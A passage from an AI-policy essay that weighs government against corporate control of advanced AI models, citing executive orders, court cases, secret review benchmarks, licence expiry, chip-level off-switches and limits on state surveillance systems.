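A critic like Thiel or Patel can accept much of this and still prefer to leave power with companies. A company cannot arrest its critics or suspend elections, and its customers can usually go to a competitor. An agency that can stop an executive from misusing a model may also give a president a way to take control of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name heads of state among the possible plotters, so their argument partly supports this worry.

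Recent events also support the critics' case. Amodei welcomed the executive order of June 2 as a step toward a larger role for government, and that same month the government took his company's newest models offline. ScheerPost's *The AI Cartel* (2026) describes a critique by the economist Jeffrey Wernick, who argues that the order is dangerous precisely because it disclaims any licensing system. He expects secret thresholds and privileged partnerships to give the federal government control over who can use the best models.

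These replies are strong as long as several companies compete and none commands armed force. They get weaker if one developer pulls far ahead, or if the police and army come to depend on its systems. The law may also restrain a company less than it restrains a government. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment research could help censors, notes that the First Amendment might protect private actors who manipulate AI systems.

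Both sides have reason to fear a close alliance between a government and one or two developers. Just Security argues that when the White House controls a chokepoint, companies with access to the president can gain power along with him. Competition would then protect people less, and the government would have less reason to restrain those companies.

### Safeguards and how they fail

The Pentagon dispute gives some support to narrow definitions, since only the designation under the broader law survived in court. But judges can read a narrow law broadly. CCIA says the D.C. Circuit turned a law meant to protect against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool for government purchasing. A definition can also be too narrow to be useful, as when California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

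The secret federal review framework gives the strongest reason to publish criteria. Kristian Stout, a scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), supported much of the executive order but warned that a process built on classified benchmarks could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage. Publishing criteria does little, however, if they are vague. China publishes exact pass rates for its AI tests, but companies still have to guess what counts as harming the national image.

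Deadlines would have helped exporters of encryption, who could be left waiting indefinitely for the State Department to decide. The later rules set a deadline, but officials could escape it by referring a case to the president. A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, officials can block an application by doing nothing, but if it counts as approval, an understaffed agency may let a dangerous model through.

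ABC's lawsuit supports the case for courts as a safeguard, because a judge halted the FCC's early review of ABC's licences. Getting that decision took months, though, and a smaller broadcaster might have given in by then. Judges may also defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case.

An expiry date forced Congress to reconsider the NSA's collection of telephone records in 2015. The same safeguard had failed in 2010 and 2011, when Congress renewed the law although many members did not know about the programme. An expiry date on a government power makes officials justify keeping it, whereas one on a company's licence means the company has to please officials again. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a time-limited licence to keep working, and acknowledges that this would amount to a remote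 off-switch. A built-in rule that applies to every chip would instead make it harder to target one owner.

When testing is separate from permission, the people who measure a danger cannot block a product themselves. In Illinois, for example, auditors check a developer's work but cannot stop a release. The separation may not last. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the executive order disclaims licensing while creating the benchmark that a mandatory system would need. Testers can also get too close to the companies they test. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

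Limits on the government's own use of AI would address the surveillance and autonomous weapons at the centre of the Pentagon dispute, and would be useful even if no AI safety agency ever existed. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six government systems, including American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, such as combining administrative data for police use and marking people as members of vulnerable groups. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. The study cannot show how common such practices are, because it covers only six systems, chosen partly for their links to surveillance and policing.

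Such limits can fail even without a change in the law. Sania and colleagues found that human oversight means little when the people operating a system ignore the rules, and that responsibility can disappear when several agencies and companies share a system. Secrecy makes this worse. The NSA collected telephone records under court orders for seven years before a leak revealed this to the public.
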